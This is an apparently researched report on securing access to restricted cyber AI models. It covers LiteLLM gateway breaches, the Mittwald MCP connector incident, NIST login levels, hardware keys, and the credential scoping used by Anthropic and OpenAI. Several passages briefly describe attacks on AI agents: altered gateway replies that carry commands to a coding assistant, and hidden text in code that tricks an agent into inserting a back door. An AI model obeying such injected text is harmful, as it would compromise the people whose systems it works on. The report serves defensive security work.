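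Attackers have tried to exploit this kind of confusion to steal keys. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes 2,704 requests that misused a gateway's connection-test feature. Each request was meant to make the gateway send its master key to an outside server. The gateway is allowed to read that key, but the attacker isn't. All the requests appear to have come from a single automated tool. The figure counts attempts, so it doesn't show how many gateways leaked a key.

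### Gateways with the example password

Gateways attract attackers because one program may hold keys for every model a company uses, according to *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* by Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google. Wiz has also measured how many gateways people leave open.

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports Wiz's scan for LiteLLM, a free gateway that Wiz finds in about a third of cloud environments. LiteLLM's setup guide contains an example administrator key, "sk-1234", which operators are supposed to replace. Of 3,074 gateways reachable from the public internet, 9.6% accepted the example key or required no key.

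The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that Wiz found the gateways in February through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and that 294 accepted the example key. Of these, 191 had no key set and would have accepted anything. The other 103 still used the example key. Anyone with administrator access can read every provider's key stored on the gateway.

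The scan is good evidence that careless installation is common, but one gateway in ten probably overestimates the rate among security teams. It covered only gateways open to the internet, and a careful company would keep its gateway on an internal network. The figure is also old. Wiz found more than 85,000 gateways in August but believes most were test systems or decoys for attackers, so nobody has a current rate.

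A strong key would not have closed every route, because LiteLLM had a separate login check for connectors, the programs that link AI models to other systems. When that check failed, Shriki explains, the gateway assumed the caller's token was meant for another service and let the caller in anyway. Even the letter "a" worked as a token. Wiz confirmed the flaw on hundreds of gateways, and attackers exploited it on decoys Wiz had set up. The flaw let them use some of the connected tools, such as a database search, depending on how the operator had configured the gateway.

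Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* shows how even a user with the lowest default permissions could combine three flaws to become an administrator and run code on the server. On an unpatched gateway, any of the bank's 300 office staff could therefore reach every model whose key the gateway held, even if the bank had set up its list of approved people correctly. An intruder who controlled the gateway could also change the model's replies. In Obsidian's demonstration, the altered replies carried commands to a coding assistant on the other side of the gateway.

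### The October attack on LiteLLM

In October 2026, an attacker inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, which put even well-run gateways at risk. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that LiteLLM's staff had published by mistake in May. The key gave access to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff quickly noticed the mistake and removed the file containing the key, but they didn't cancel the key.

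On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The tool only needed to propose code changes, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account and carried all the owner's permissions. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers and searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI models.

LiteLLM normally required each release to be approved from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. That week, it had relaxed the rule so that any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. The original rule might not have stopped the attack, because the attacker could have used the owner's token to switch it off, but doing so would have left more obvious traces.

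The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared at 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM noticed it shortly before 13:00, blocked the main download at 13:23 and removed the last copies about an hour later. The malware collected passwords and cloud credentials from the machine it ran on. It also took the AI providers' keys from the gateway's database, according to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026).

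Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package by people and automated systems (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The number of victims could be much smaller, since one company's systems may download the same package many times a day. About four and a half hours after the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

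Wiz thought the tests matched a common crime in which thieves run AI models at someone else's expense. These thieves may not care about hacking tools, but if one of the stolen credentials had opened a cloud account with Defense Access, the same test might have shown them Mythos, a restricted cyber model.

It was the second such attack on LiteLLM in 2026. The first, in March, may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations (Ofonagoro, 2026, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*).

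Checking the software's digital signature would not have caught the malicious version in October, because LiteLLM's own release system had built and signed it. Waiting a day before installing new releases would have been enough to avoid it, but that delay also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer. A bank could wait by default and install urgent security fixes sooner, once someone has checked that they are genuine.

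### Connectors

A connector lets an AI assistant read or change things in another system. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for such links. The program on the other system's side is called an MCP server.

The analyst might ask the assistant to fetch the malicious file from one of the bank's servers before analyzing it. The model's maker receives the prompt under the analyst's account, or under the gateway's account if there is a gateway. The connector then requests the file from the server, using a token that proves the analyst has logged in there. A connector that serves many people therefore handles all their tokens.

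Mittwald, a German web hosting company, ran an MCP server that let customers manage their websites through an AI assistant. An attacker used a flaw in the server to steal the session tokens of customers who had used it (David, 2026, *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*). A session token shows that someone has already logged in, so the thief doesn't need a password.

According to the company's timeline in KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026), the attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October and spent the next few days behaving like a normal customer. On 27 October, they registered another account and exploited the flaw within minutes. Mittwald noticed the attack on 4 November, blocked an account and switched off the MCP server.

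The attacker compromised 56 customer projects in those eight days. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) says it was unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source software it used.

On 6 November, Mittwald found no further activity by the attacker. But it was attacked a second time on the night before 12 November and had to shut down its customer systems again. KIberblick advised everyone who had used the connector since 27 October to replace their keys and passwords. Switching off a connector doesn't cancel credentials that someone has already copied through it.

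The stolen tokens gave access to hosting accounts, so the case doesn't show that connectors expose AI models. The closest parallel for a restricted model would be a connector to the model itself. For example, if the bank's security team offered its Mythos-based malware analyst as a tool that other departments' assistants could call, everyone who used those assistants could send requests to Mythos, even without an Anthropic account.

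Such a connector could also become a confused deputy. On 20 October, the developers of the official MCP software for TypeScript announced five flaws in it. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) explains that one of them made servers accept tokens issued for a different service. A token for the bank's calendar might therefore have given access to the malware analyst too. To fix this flaw, operators had to change a setting as well as install the update.

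### What the makers can enforce

Anthropic and OpenAI can enforce some of their rules on their own servers. Others depend on the customer keeping a promise.

| Rule | What the maker can check | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic approves each linked cloud account | An administrator controls the account and has turned on the tier | The customer lets only suitable people into the account |
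| Staff must run a managed service | The request comes from an approved workspace | A person wrote the prompt and reviewed the result |
| Customers can't direct a constrained product | The product worked as described when the maker reviewed it | Later versions work the same way |
| OpenAI forbids resale, proxying and customer-facing use | The project has approval and has Daybreak turned on | No outsider's request is behind it |

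The ban on proxying is the hardest to enforce. A company that forwards an outsider's request uses its own valid credential, so the request can look exactly like one from its staff. OpenAI's list of approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber doesn't prevent this, because the forwarding program can run inside the approved network. The list is more useful against a thief who copies a key and tries to use it from another network.

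A maker may struggle to detect resale from the pattern of requests, because a reseller and a penetration-testing firm approved to work for clients could both send requests at all hours about the systems of many unrelated companies. The maker could ask for a label identifying the end user with each request, but a dishonest reseller could invent the labels. Anthropic's enrolment links provide stronger evidence, because the platform's customer has to sign in to Anthropic to apply.

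Contracts still deter some misuse. A security company that has put an officer's name on its application could lose access to the model and its customers' trust if it broke the rules. The threat of removal would do little to deter someone who had stolen the company's credential.

Customers may not know which model a security product uses, so the bank can ask each supplier whether its product uses a restricted model and whether the model's maker has approved that particular product. Approval for the supplier's consulting service, for example, would not cover its scanner.

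## Authentication: what it proves about the caller

A reseller's forwarded requests can look genuine because a credential identifies an account, not the person using it. Identity proofing checks the applicant and authentication checks each login, but neither shows who is using the account. When an analyst at the example bank logs in, Anthropic learns at most that someone has the credentials for an account the bank chose to add.

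### Assurance levels

NIST grades identity proofing and authentication separately. NIST's *Change Log* explains that an earlier revision of the guidelines split them because a service may need strong authentication without knowing much about a person's identity. For example, a forum could let a researcher log in with a nickname and a hardware key. The forum could verify that the same key was used each time, but not whose key it was. The reverse is also common, as when a customer shows a passport on the first day and then protects the account with an easily guessed password.

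The current version of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) has three identity assurance levels (IAL1 to IAL3) and three authentication assurance levels (AAL1 to AAL3). At IAL1, comparing the applicant's face with the photo on a document is optional, according to NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*. At IAL3, the applicant attends a supervised session in person and gives a biometric sample, such as a fingerprint.

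The authentication levels depend on *factors*: something a person knows (a password), has (a phone or hardware key) or is (a fingerprint).

| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the caller proves | Control of at least one factor | Control of two different factors | Control of two factors, including a cryptographic key |
| Protection against fake login sites | Optional | The service must offer it | Required |
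| Can the user copy the key to another device? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Longest session before a new login | 30 days (recommended) | 24 hours (recommended) | 12 hours (required) |
| Recommended limit on inactivity | None | 1 hour | 15 minutes |

A hardware key with a PIN can meet AAL3, while a password with a texted code can reach AAL2 at most. NIST wrote these guidelines for US federal agencies, so Anthropic and OpenAI don't have to follow them, and neither appears to claim a particular level for its cyber programme.

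### How a hardware key works

FIDO2 is a set of open standards for logging in with cryptographic keys instead of passwords. The analyst first registers a hardware key, a small device that plugs into a laptop or taps against a phone:

1. The analyst logs in to the provider's site in some other way and asks to add a key.
2. The hardware key creates two linked numbers. It keeps the private key inside the device and gives the site the public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key, but can't make one.
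3. The hardware key links this pair to the site's domain name, and the site stores the public key with the analyst's account.

Each later login works like this:

1. The site sends a *challenge*, a random number that it hasn't used before. NIST requires at least 64 bits, which allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the hardware key, along with the domain name of the site that is actually open.
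3. The analyst enters a PIN and touches the key. The key finds the private key for that domain and uses it to sign the challenge and the domain name.
4. The site checks the signature with the stored public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the domain name is its own.

A thief who recorded one login couldn't replay it, because the next challenge would be different. Stealing the site's database would give the thief only public keys, which can't be used to sign a challenge.

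Suppose a criminal copies the login page, puts it at a slightly misspelled address and emails the analyst a link. If the bank uses passwords and texted codes, the analyst types the password into the fake page, which passes it to the real site within a second. The real site texts the analyst a code, which the analyst also types into the fake page. The fake page passes on the code, and the real site logs the criminal in. Codes from an authenticator app have the same weakness, because nothing ties a typed code to the site where the person meant to use it.

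The fake page can also forward a real challenge to an analyst with a hardware key. But the browser gives the device the misspelled domain name, and the device has no private key for that domain, so the login fails even if the analyst is fooled. NIST calls this *phishing resistance*, which requires that the protection not depend on the user's vigilance.

This protection has two gaps. An attacker who took over the provider's real domain name and obtained a fraudulent certificate for it could make a fake site look genuine to the browser. NIST therefore prefers systems that tie the signature to one encrypted connection, as US government smart cards do, though it accepts both methods. A more likely problem is that an account still accepts a password and texted code as a backup. An attacker can then use a fake page to tell the user that the hardware key isn't working and ask for the code.

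### Synced passkeys and attestation

FIDO2 login credentials are often called passkeys. Many people keep them on a phone or in a password manager, which copies the private key to their other devices through a cloud account. These synced passkeys resist fake sites as well as hardware keys do. But an intruder who gets into the cloud account may be able to copy them, and some password managers let users share them with other people. NIST therefore bars synced passkeys from AAL3.

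A site that accepts only hardware keys must be able to recognise them. The data sent when a passkey is registered includes whether it can be copied to another device and whether it has been, but software could falsify this. *Attestation* is stronger evidence. The manufacturer builds a separate signing key into each device, which the device uses to sign a statement of its make and model. The site checks that signature against the manufacturer's certificate and can then look up whether that model allows private keys to leave the device.

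Attestation identifies the model of a hardware key but not its owner. A contractor could register a genuine key and then lend it to a friend, along with the PIN. The contractor couldn't use the key while the friend had it, whereas two people can use copies of a synced passkey at the same time.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

OpenAI's strictest login rules apply to individuals. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* said that individual members using its most capable cyber models would need Advanced Account Security, an otherwise optional setting, from 1 June. OpenAI later also required a hardware key, by 1 September according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. It eventually gave existing users until 1 October.

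The setting described in OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* turns off passwords, emailed and texted codes, and account recovery by email, so a fake site can't exploit them as a backup way in. Users need at least two passkeys or hardware keys, including one that works across devices. For Daybreak, one must be a physical key with current FIDO2 certification and a private key that can't leave the device. OpenAI checks the key's model by attestation and doesn't currently accept two models made by TrustKey.

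The second method can be a synced passkey, and OpenAI does not appear to have said whether Daybreak requires the hardware key at every login. If it doesn't, a thief with a copy of the passkey could log in without the hardware key.

A user who turns off Advanced Account Security can lose Daybreak approval and would have to verify their identity again to get it back. This is useful because an intruder couldn't weaken the login and still keep the cyber access.

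The setting isn't available on enterprise-managed accounts. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* instead requires organisations to verify their business through Persona, an identity-checking company. Those with Daybreak Red must also enforce single sign-on, in which staff log in to their organisation's own system, which then confirms their identity to OpenAI. In April, OpenAI let organisations attest that their single sign-on was phishing-resistant.

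Anthropic requires phishing-resistant multi-factor login for Red Team and Specialized Access, and will extend the rule to Defense Access on 15 December. Until then, any multi-factor login will do for Defense Access, including a texted code. For organisations, Anthropic asks for an attestation. Both companies therefore check some requirements themselves and take the customer's word for others:

| Requirement | Who has to meet it | How the maker knows |
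|---|---|---|
| Hardware key | Individuals in OpenAI's Daybreak | Checks the device by attestation |
| No passwords or texted codes | Individuals in OpenAI's Daybreak | Controls the setting |
| Single sign-on | OpenAI Daybreak Red organisations | Can see whether it is on |
| Phishing-resistant login | Anthropic's upper tiers, and Defense Access from 15 December | The customer attests |
| Limits or a ban on API keys | Anthropic customers using Claude Console | Claude Console checks the workspace's settings |
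| Company-controlled devices and background checks | Anthropic's upper tiers | The customer attests |

One reason to rely on attestation is that with single sign-on, Anthropic or OpenAI can't directly observe the analyst using a hardware key. The bank's system handles the login and sends the model's maker a signed message confirming it. The message can include how the analyst logged in, but the bank's system supplies that information too. Requiring single sign-on also doesn't guarantee a strong login, since a company could protect its system with passwords and texted codes.

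Before signing the attestation, the bank can check that it is true by trying to log in to a dummy account without a hardware key. It should repeat the test with every backup login method. It should also check the emergency accounts that administrators keep for outages, because these often have weaker logins.

### How a program proves its identity

A program can't touch a hardware key, and Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out the dilemma this creates. If every program needed someone to log in with a key, automated work could stop whenever nobody was available, but if one login is enough, a thief who steals the resulting session or API key doesn't need the hardware key. OpenAI still lets approved organisations' programs use API keys, so an intruder who copied one could bypass the company's login system, although requests to GPT-6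 Cyber must normally also come from an approved network.

Anthropic recommends *workload identity federation*, in which a program proves where it is running instead of storing a key. Suppose the bank's overnight malware script runs on a cloud platform. Federation typically works in six steps:

1. An administrator at the bank tells the model's maker which cloud platform to trust and which program on it may use the workspace. This happens once.
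2. When the script starts, the platform gives it a signed statement that names the platform, the script and the service meant to receive the statement. The statement expires soon afterwards.
3. The script sends the statement to the maker's token service.
4. The token service checks the signature against the platform's public key. It then checks the recipient, the expiry time and whether the script matches the administrator's rule.
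5. If everything matches, the service returns a short-lived token for that workspace.
6. The script sends the token with its requests to the model, and gets a new one in the same way when it expires.

The bank has no long-lived key to lose. The LiteLLM attacker used a key in October that staff had published by mistake in May. A token from step 5 would have expired long before October.

The administrator's rule has to be narrow. Some platforms run programs for thousands of customers and sign all their statements with the same keys. If the rule checked only that the statement came from the platform, any of those customers could get a token for the bank's workspace. Trusting every program in the bank's own cloud account would be safer, but would still let in developers who had no reason to use the model.

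Even a narrow rule identifies a program but not the people who can edit it. NIST similarly warns services not to treat an access token as a sign that the user is present, since the token may still work long after the user has left.

### When the right credentials are in the wrong hands

NIST designed its levels to prevent theft but concedes that when users collude with an attacker, "virtually nothing can be done from an authentication perspective". Even at AAL3, the contractor in the April incident could have run a small program that passed friends' prompts to the model.

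A service can look for signs of sharing during a session, such as a change in location, browser or typing rhythm. This might catch a friend in another city, but not prompts that the contractor pastes in for the friend. NIST notes that most of these checks raise privacy concerns, because the service has to record how each person normally behaves.

Malware can take over a session without the user's help. If it copies an ordinary session cookie, which works like the tokens stolen from Mittwald, an intruder can use the account from another computer until the session ends. With a 12-hour limit, a cookie stolen an hour after login works for at most 11 more hours. The inactivity limit helps less, because the intruder can keep the session active.

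Newer browser technology can tie a session to a secret stored on the device, so a copied cookie is useless elsewhere. But malware on the analyst's laptop could still send prompts from there, or start its own login and wait for the analyst to touch the security key. Requiring a touch makes it harder for the malware to log in unnoticed, though an analyst who logs in several times a day might not question one more request.

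Account recovery can let an attacker bypass a strong login. If an AAL3 user passed identity proofing at IAL1 or IAL2, NIST allows recovery with two codes obtained in different ways, such as one printed at enrolment and one sent by text. Someone who found the printout and intercepted the text could register their own hardware key, and every later login with it would look phishing-resistant. NIST requires the service to notify the user of any recovery, and that notice may be the only warning.

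Help-desk staff, including those at an outside firm, can cause the same problem if they believe a caller's story and reset the login. OpenAI removes this risk for individuals by not letting its support staff reset logins protected by Advanced Account Security. A user who loses every passkey and hardware key has to enter a recovery key saved at enrolment and then wait 48 hours, which gives the real owner time to notice if a thief has entered the recovery key.

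An analyst who loses their hardware keys during a cyberattack also has to wait two days, so a spare kept in a safe is well worth its price. A user who also loses the recovery keys may never get the account back. An enterprise can't use this setting, but it can require a similar delay before anyone replaces an analyst's hardware key.

### The Daybreak Blue verification fault

Identity proofing can also fail, and a hardware key doesn't correct the mistake. In 2026, OpenAI found a technical fault in its own verification process and removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue accounts affected. The company apologised and told those users to apply again under its current rules, with no guarantee of approval. It has not said how many people lost access, or whether the fault had let in anyone who should have failed verification.

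Several users described losing access in the OpenAI forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). One had used the programme for more than a month before losing access without warning. Support staff blamed a technical fault and advised the user to apply again, but the new check found the user ineligible. Support then said it could neither restore the old result nor change the new one. Another user reported the same message on 19 August, a day after using Daybreak Blue normally.

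Only the users' own reports are public, so we can't tell whether the second check was wrong or corrected a mistake in the first. If the fault did approve the wrong people, stronger logins would have protected their accounts from thieves but wouldn't have stopped those people from using the models.

An administrator at an enterprise such as a bank can make a similar mistake by adding the wrong one of two employees with the same name. To prevent this, the bank can match every account to a staff number and have the employee's manager confirm the match.

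### Privacy and excluded researchers

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that Anthropic also uses Persona for identity checks. A breach at Persona could be especially serious for people who investigate criminal hackers and don't want those hackers to know their names. Forrester expects the checks to deter misuse and make activity easier to trace to a user. It also expects that Anthropic will have to defend its privacy promises and the fairness of its appeals.

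Hardware keys exclude some people too. Forrester notes that they may be unavailable in some countries and harder to use for people with limited vision or dexterity. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. People who joined as individuals with a work email address have also had problems, because Advanced Account Security isn't available if an employer has claimed that email domain. In a forum post, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, one such member said OpenAI's support staff had suggested using a personal address. The member opened a new account and completed Persona's check, but OpenAI's system still refused access. Even if the new account had been approved, the employer would no longer have been able to close the member's account when they left.

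Forrester suggests software passkeys, synced securely through a password manager, as a more convenient alternative to hardware keys. Passkeys would stop fake login sites from working and save people the cost of a device, but they would bring back the risk of copying. That risk matters more for a restricted cyber model than for most accounts because buyers may pay for access. The FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models behind a physical* argues that hardware keys make compromised accounts more expensive to create and resell. The alliance promotes these keys, but its reasoning is sound. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published figures on stolen accounts before and after the new rules, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

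A hardware key is inexpensive for most professionals and reliably protects against fake login sites. Government ID is harder to justify on security grounds alone, since it doesn't stop an approved user from sharing access. Its main benefit is that a banned user can't simply return under a new name. A maker could get part of that benefit by accepting researchers who have a long public record of finding vulnerabilities under a pseudonym, since they would lose a reputation that took years to build if they were banned. But a pseudonym couldn't satisfy an order like the one in June, which depended on nationality.

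Model makers could more easily help wrongly rejected researchers by having a person review failed checks. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, so an honest applicant may not know what to correct.

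## Scoped credentials: limiting what a login or key can do

Even a perfect identity check doesn't settle how much an account's owner, or a thief who takes over the account, can do with it. That depends on the credential's *scope*, the limits on what it is good for. A scope can cover six dimensions:

- Holder: the person or program that may use the credential
- Model: the models it works with
- Action: what the holder may do, such as send prompts, read stored files or create new keys
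- Workspace: the parts of the customer's account where it works
- Network: the internet addresses it works from
- Time: how long it works

### Narrowing one API key

Suppose the example bank uses a model maker that sets no limits of its own. The bank has a single API key, which never expires and works from anywhere for every model and workspace. The overnight malware script, a reporting program and several analysts' laptops all use it. The bank now narrows the script's access one dimension at a time.

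| Dimension | New limit | Misuse it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The script gets its own key, and the bank cancels the shared one | A former analyst uses an old copy of the shared key |
| Model | Only the model the script needs | Someone switches to a more capable model on the day it comes out |
| Action | Only sending prompts and reading replies | Someone reads files that analysts have uploaded |
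| Workspace | Only the malware-analysis workspace | Someone asks for exploits in the red team's workspace |
| Network | Only the address of the bank's server | An outsider uses a copied key at home |
| Time | One hour | Someone finds the key in an old file months later |

The bank starts with who holds the key because a shared key must have every permission that any of its users needs. Until the reporting program has its own key, the bank can't remove the shared key's access to the models and workspaces that only that program uses.

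None of these limits restricts the content of a prompt. If a developer who can edit the script requests something harmful in the right workspace, only the maker's safeguards can stop the model from answering.

### How long a stolen credential works

If a credential leaks at a random point in its lifetime, it stays usable for half that lifetime on average. A thief could use a seven-day key for an average of 3.5 days and a one-hour token for an average of 30 minutes.

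Thieves also need time to use a stolen credential. The chance that it still works after a delay is one minus the ratio of the delay to the credential's full lifetime. After four and a half hours, roughly the delay in the October LiteLLM attack, a seven-day key would have a 97% chance of still working, and a one-hour token would have none.

Leaks don't always happen at random moments, though. People often paste a key into a settings file on the day they create it, and a thief who finds it that day can use it for nearly the full seven days.

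The averages also apply only if the thief steals the credential once and can't renew it. Suppose malware sits on the bank's server for ten days and copies each new credential as it arrives. The thief would have access for ten days and about 30 minutes with one-hour tokens, and for about 13.5 days with seven-day keys that nobody cancels early. The shorter lifetime reduces the thief's access by only about a quarter, because most of that access occurs while the malware is still on the server.

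A thief may also steal the *refresh token* that many systems issue so that a program can get new access tokens. With a copy, the thief could keep renewing access until someone cancelled the refresh token. For apps that have no credentials of their own, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) requires the server either to tie the refresh token to a secret on the user's device or to replace it at every use. If the server replaces it, the thief and the real user eventually present the same token, and the server can treat the second attempt as a sign of theft.

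With workload identity federation, a program renews its access using a signed statement from its platform. According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, each new token lasts at most twice the time left on that statement, with a minimum of one minute. A thief who copied a statement with 10 minutes left could get at most 20 minutes of access from it. But someone who controlled the machine could keep requesting new statements from the platform.

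### Leaked keys that nobody cancels

An expiry date disables a leaked credential even if nobody notices the leak. Owners often fail to cancel leaked credentials. The security company GitGuardian searches public code on GitHub for passwords, keys and tokens, which it calls secrets. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), 64% of the secrets the company had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

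Nearly 70% of the same secrets had worked a year earlier, so fewer than a tenth of those stopped working during 2025. At that rate, half of the remaining secrets would stop working in roughly eight years. Newer leaks were more likely to work, and GitGuardian reports that 77% of the secrets found in 2025 did.

GitGuardian sells software for finding and managing leaked secrets, so it benefits if companies find these figures alarming. Its repeated tests of the same secrets are still good evidence that many owners never revoke them. They are weaker evidence about security teams, because public GitHub includes abandoned hobby projects. A working secret also may not give access to anything valuable.

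GitGuardian also counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, up 81% on the previous year. It found 24,008 different secrets in settings files for MCP connectors and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. People are leaking AI keys as they did older ones, but these figures cover many kinds of service, so they don't measure how often keys to restricted models leak. If every key in the 2022 group had expired after seven days, none would have worked in 2026, whether or not its owner knew about the leak.

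### Tokens that name both the user and the program

A short life limits a thief's time but doesn't solve the problem of the bank's shared gateway, which sends everyone's requests under one credential. Token exchange can solve it if the model's maker supports it. It is part of OAuth, a widely used set of standards for giving programs limited access to other services. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a program can trade one token for another that suits the next system. At the bank, it could work like this:

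1. An analyst logs in, and the bank's login system issues a token that the gateway accepts.
2. The gateway sends this token to a token service, along with a second token that proves the gateway's own identity.
3. The token service checks both tokens and decides whether this gateway may act for this analyst. The analyst's token can contain a field, "may_act", that names the gateway as an approved program.
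4. The token service issues a new token that names both the analyst and the gateway.
5. The gateway sends the new token to the model's maker with the analyst's prompt.

The new token might contain these fields:

| Field | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| sub | The user | The analyst |
| act | The program acting for the user | The bank's gateway |
| aud | The service that should accept the token | The model's maker |
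| scope | What the token allows | Sending prompts |
| exp | When the token expires | One minute from now |

If the marketing employee asked for Mythos through the same gateway, the token would identify that employee, and the maker's server could refuse the request.

The gateway could also leave out its own token in step 2. The new token would then name only the analyst, and the maker couldn't tell that a program was involved. Jones and colleagues call this *impersonation*, as opposed to *delegation*, in which the token names both the analyst and the gateway. Delegation is better for a restricted model because investigators can see which program sent a suspicious request.

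Some requests pass through several programs. If a coding assistant calls the gateway, the token can list the assistant as an earlier participant, but under the standard, the receiving server ignores earlier participants when it decides on access. A bank that wants to block the assistant from using Mythos therefore has to configure its token service to refuse the exchange.

Exchanging a token for a new one doesn't cancel the original, and the new token may keep working even if the original is later cancelled. This is a good reason to make the new token short-lived. In one of the standard's examples, it lasts a minute.

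Anthropic's federation uses a related standard, in which each token represents a *service account*, a program's identity. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* explains that each program can have its own identity and audit trail instead of a shared API key. Anthropic can then distinguish the overnight script from the gateway, but it can't distinguish between the gateway's users.

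As of April 2026, there was also no consistent way to describe AI agents acting for people. Existing standards provide the parts, including the "act" field, but two companies may use them differently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposed a consistent approach that month. It was an individual's draft, due to expire on 1 November 2026, so the bank can't assume that its suppliers follow it.

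### Tokens that fail on another machine

Anthropic's short-lived tokens and OpenAI's API keys are both bearer credentials, which work for anyone who has a copy. A *sender-constrained* token works only for a program that also holds a particular private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues) describes one way to build such a token.

The program creates a private key and a matching public key, as a hardware key does when a user registers it. The token service ties the token to the public key. For every request, the program uses the private key to sign a new proof, which contains the request's web address and type, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The server accepts the token only if the signature matches the public key and the proof's details match the request.

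A thief who copies the token from a log file and tries it on another computer can't sign the proof, so the server rejects the token. This protection works best when the private key can't leave the device, because otherwise malware could copy the key along with the token.

Malware on the original machine can still send requests through the program. It might also sign proofs dated in the future and copy them and the token to another computer. The server can block these pre-signed proofs by requiring each proof to include a recent random value that the server chose and the malware couldn't have predicted.

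DPoP's signature covers the web address of a request but not its body, which usually contains the prompt and the model's name. DPoP therefore limits who can use a token, but other checks have to limit which models the token can reach and what actions it allows.

Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that OAuth services generally use sender-constrained tokens, which work only for the client they were issued to. They also advise limiting each token to one service, and to particular data and actions on that service. If a maker used sender-constrained tokens for its restricted models, a token copied from one client would not work on another. Neither a hardware key at login nor a one-hour expiry provides this protection.

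### What Anthropic and OpenAI limit

The two companies limit access in different ways. The table covers programs that connect directly to each company's service, under the rules in effect in early December 2026.

| Dimension | Anthropic's Claude Console | OpenAI's API |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | A service account for each program, if the customer sets one up | A key belongs to one project |
| Model | Each tier covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models together | The request names a model that the organisation has approval for |
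| Action | A federated token can do what an API key for the workspace can do, by default | A setting in the request selects standard or reduced safeguards |
| Workspace or project | An administrator chooses it, and it can't be the default one | An organisation owner chooses it, and it can't be the default one |
| Network | Organisations in the upper tiers attest that they control outbound connections | GPT-6 Cyber requests must come from an approved address by default |
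| Time | Seven-day keys in Defense Access until 15 December, then no API keys | The Daybreak onboarding guide sets no maximum life for keys |

Anthropic requires customers to turn off API keys in workspaces with Red Team or Specialized Access, and will extend this requirement to workspaces with Defense Access on 15 December. A workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the rules.

The change cuts the average life of a stolen credential from 3.5 days to 30 minutes if the customer keeps the default one-hour token. But Anthropic lets customers choose any length from one minute to 24 hours. At the maximum, a stolen token would last 12 hours on average, which is still one-seventh as long as a stolen key lasted under the old system.

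A program can also keep using an old API key after its owners think they have switched to federation. Anthropic's software looks for an API key before it looks for federation settings, so a key left on the machine takes priority without warning. The bank should check which credential the program is using, remove the old key everywhere and then cancel it. In a Defense Access workspace, a script still using an API key would presumably stop working on 15 December.

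At OpenAI, only owners of the whole organisation can turn on Daybreak for a project, so owning the project isn't enough. Each key belongs to one project. If a bank turns on reduced safeguards for its security project, a key from its public chatbot can't reach them.

Each request selects a tier through a setting that OpenAI calls "access_programs.cyber", which mainly protects against accidents. A request to GPT-6.1 Terra that leaves it out gets standard safeguards, even if the project has Daybreak Red, so a program that shares the project but doesn't need hacking help won't get it by default. The setting doesn't stop a thief who has the project's key, because the thief can add it to their own requests.

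The network allowlist does more against theft, because the server rejects even a valid key from any other address. According to OpenAI's *IP allowlist*, a list can have up to 50 entries, each either one address or a range. The check has four limits that an enterprise could easily miss:

- It uses the public address that reaches OpenAI. If a whole office shares one public address, a copied key works from every desk.
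- A project's own list replaces the organisation's list. If the organisation allows one address and a project allows a range of 256, the project accepts all 256.
- It covers API requests but not people signing in. An analyst who uses GPT-6 Cyber by signing in to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, needs other protection.
- A change can take up to 15 minutes to work, so a test immediately after removing an address may be misleading.

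The outbound controls that Anthropic asks about presumably limit what the customer's machines can connect to. They could stop an approved tester's agent from attacking an outside system, but a thief could still use a copied token elsewhere.

### An agent that needs the model and write access to code

Suppose the bank wants an agent to find flaws in its software and fix them. The agent needs permission to prompt a restricted cyber model and to change the bank's code. Each permission is reasonable alone, but together they create two new risks. Text hidden in the code could trick the agent into adding a back door, and anyone who can change the agent's code can use its access to the model.

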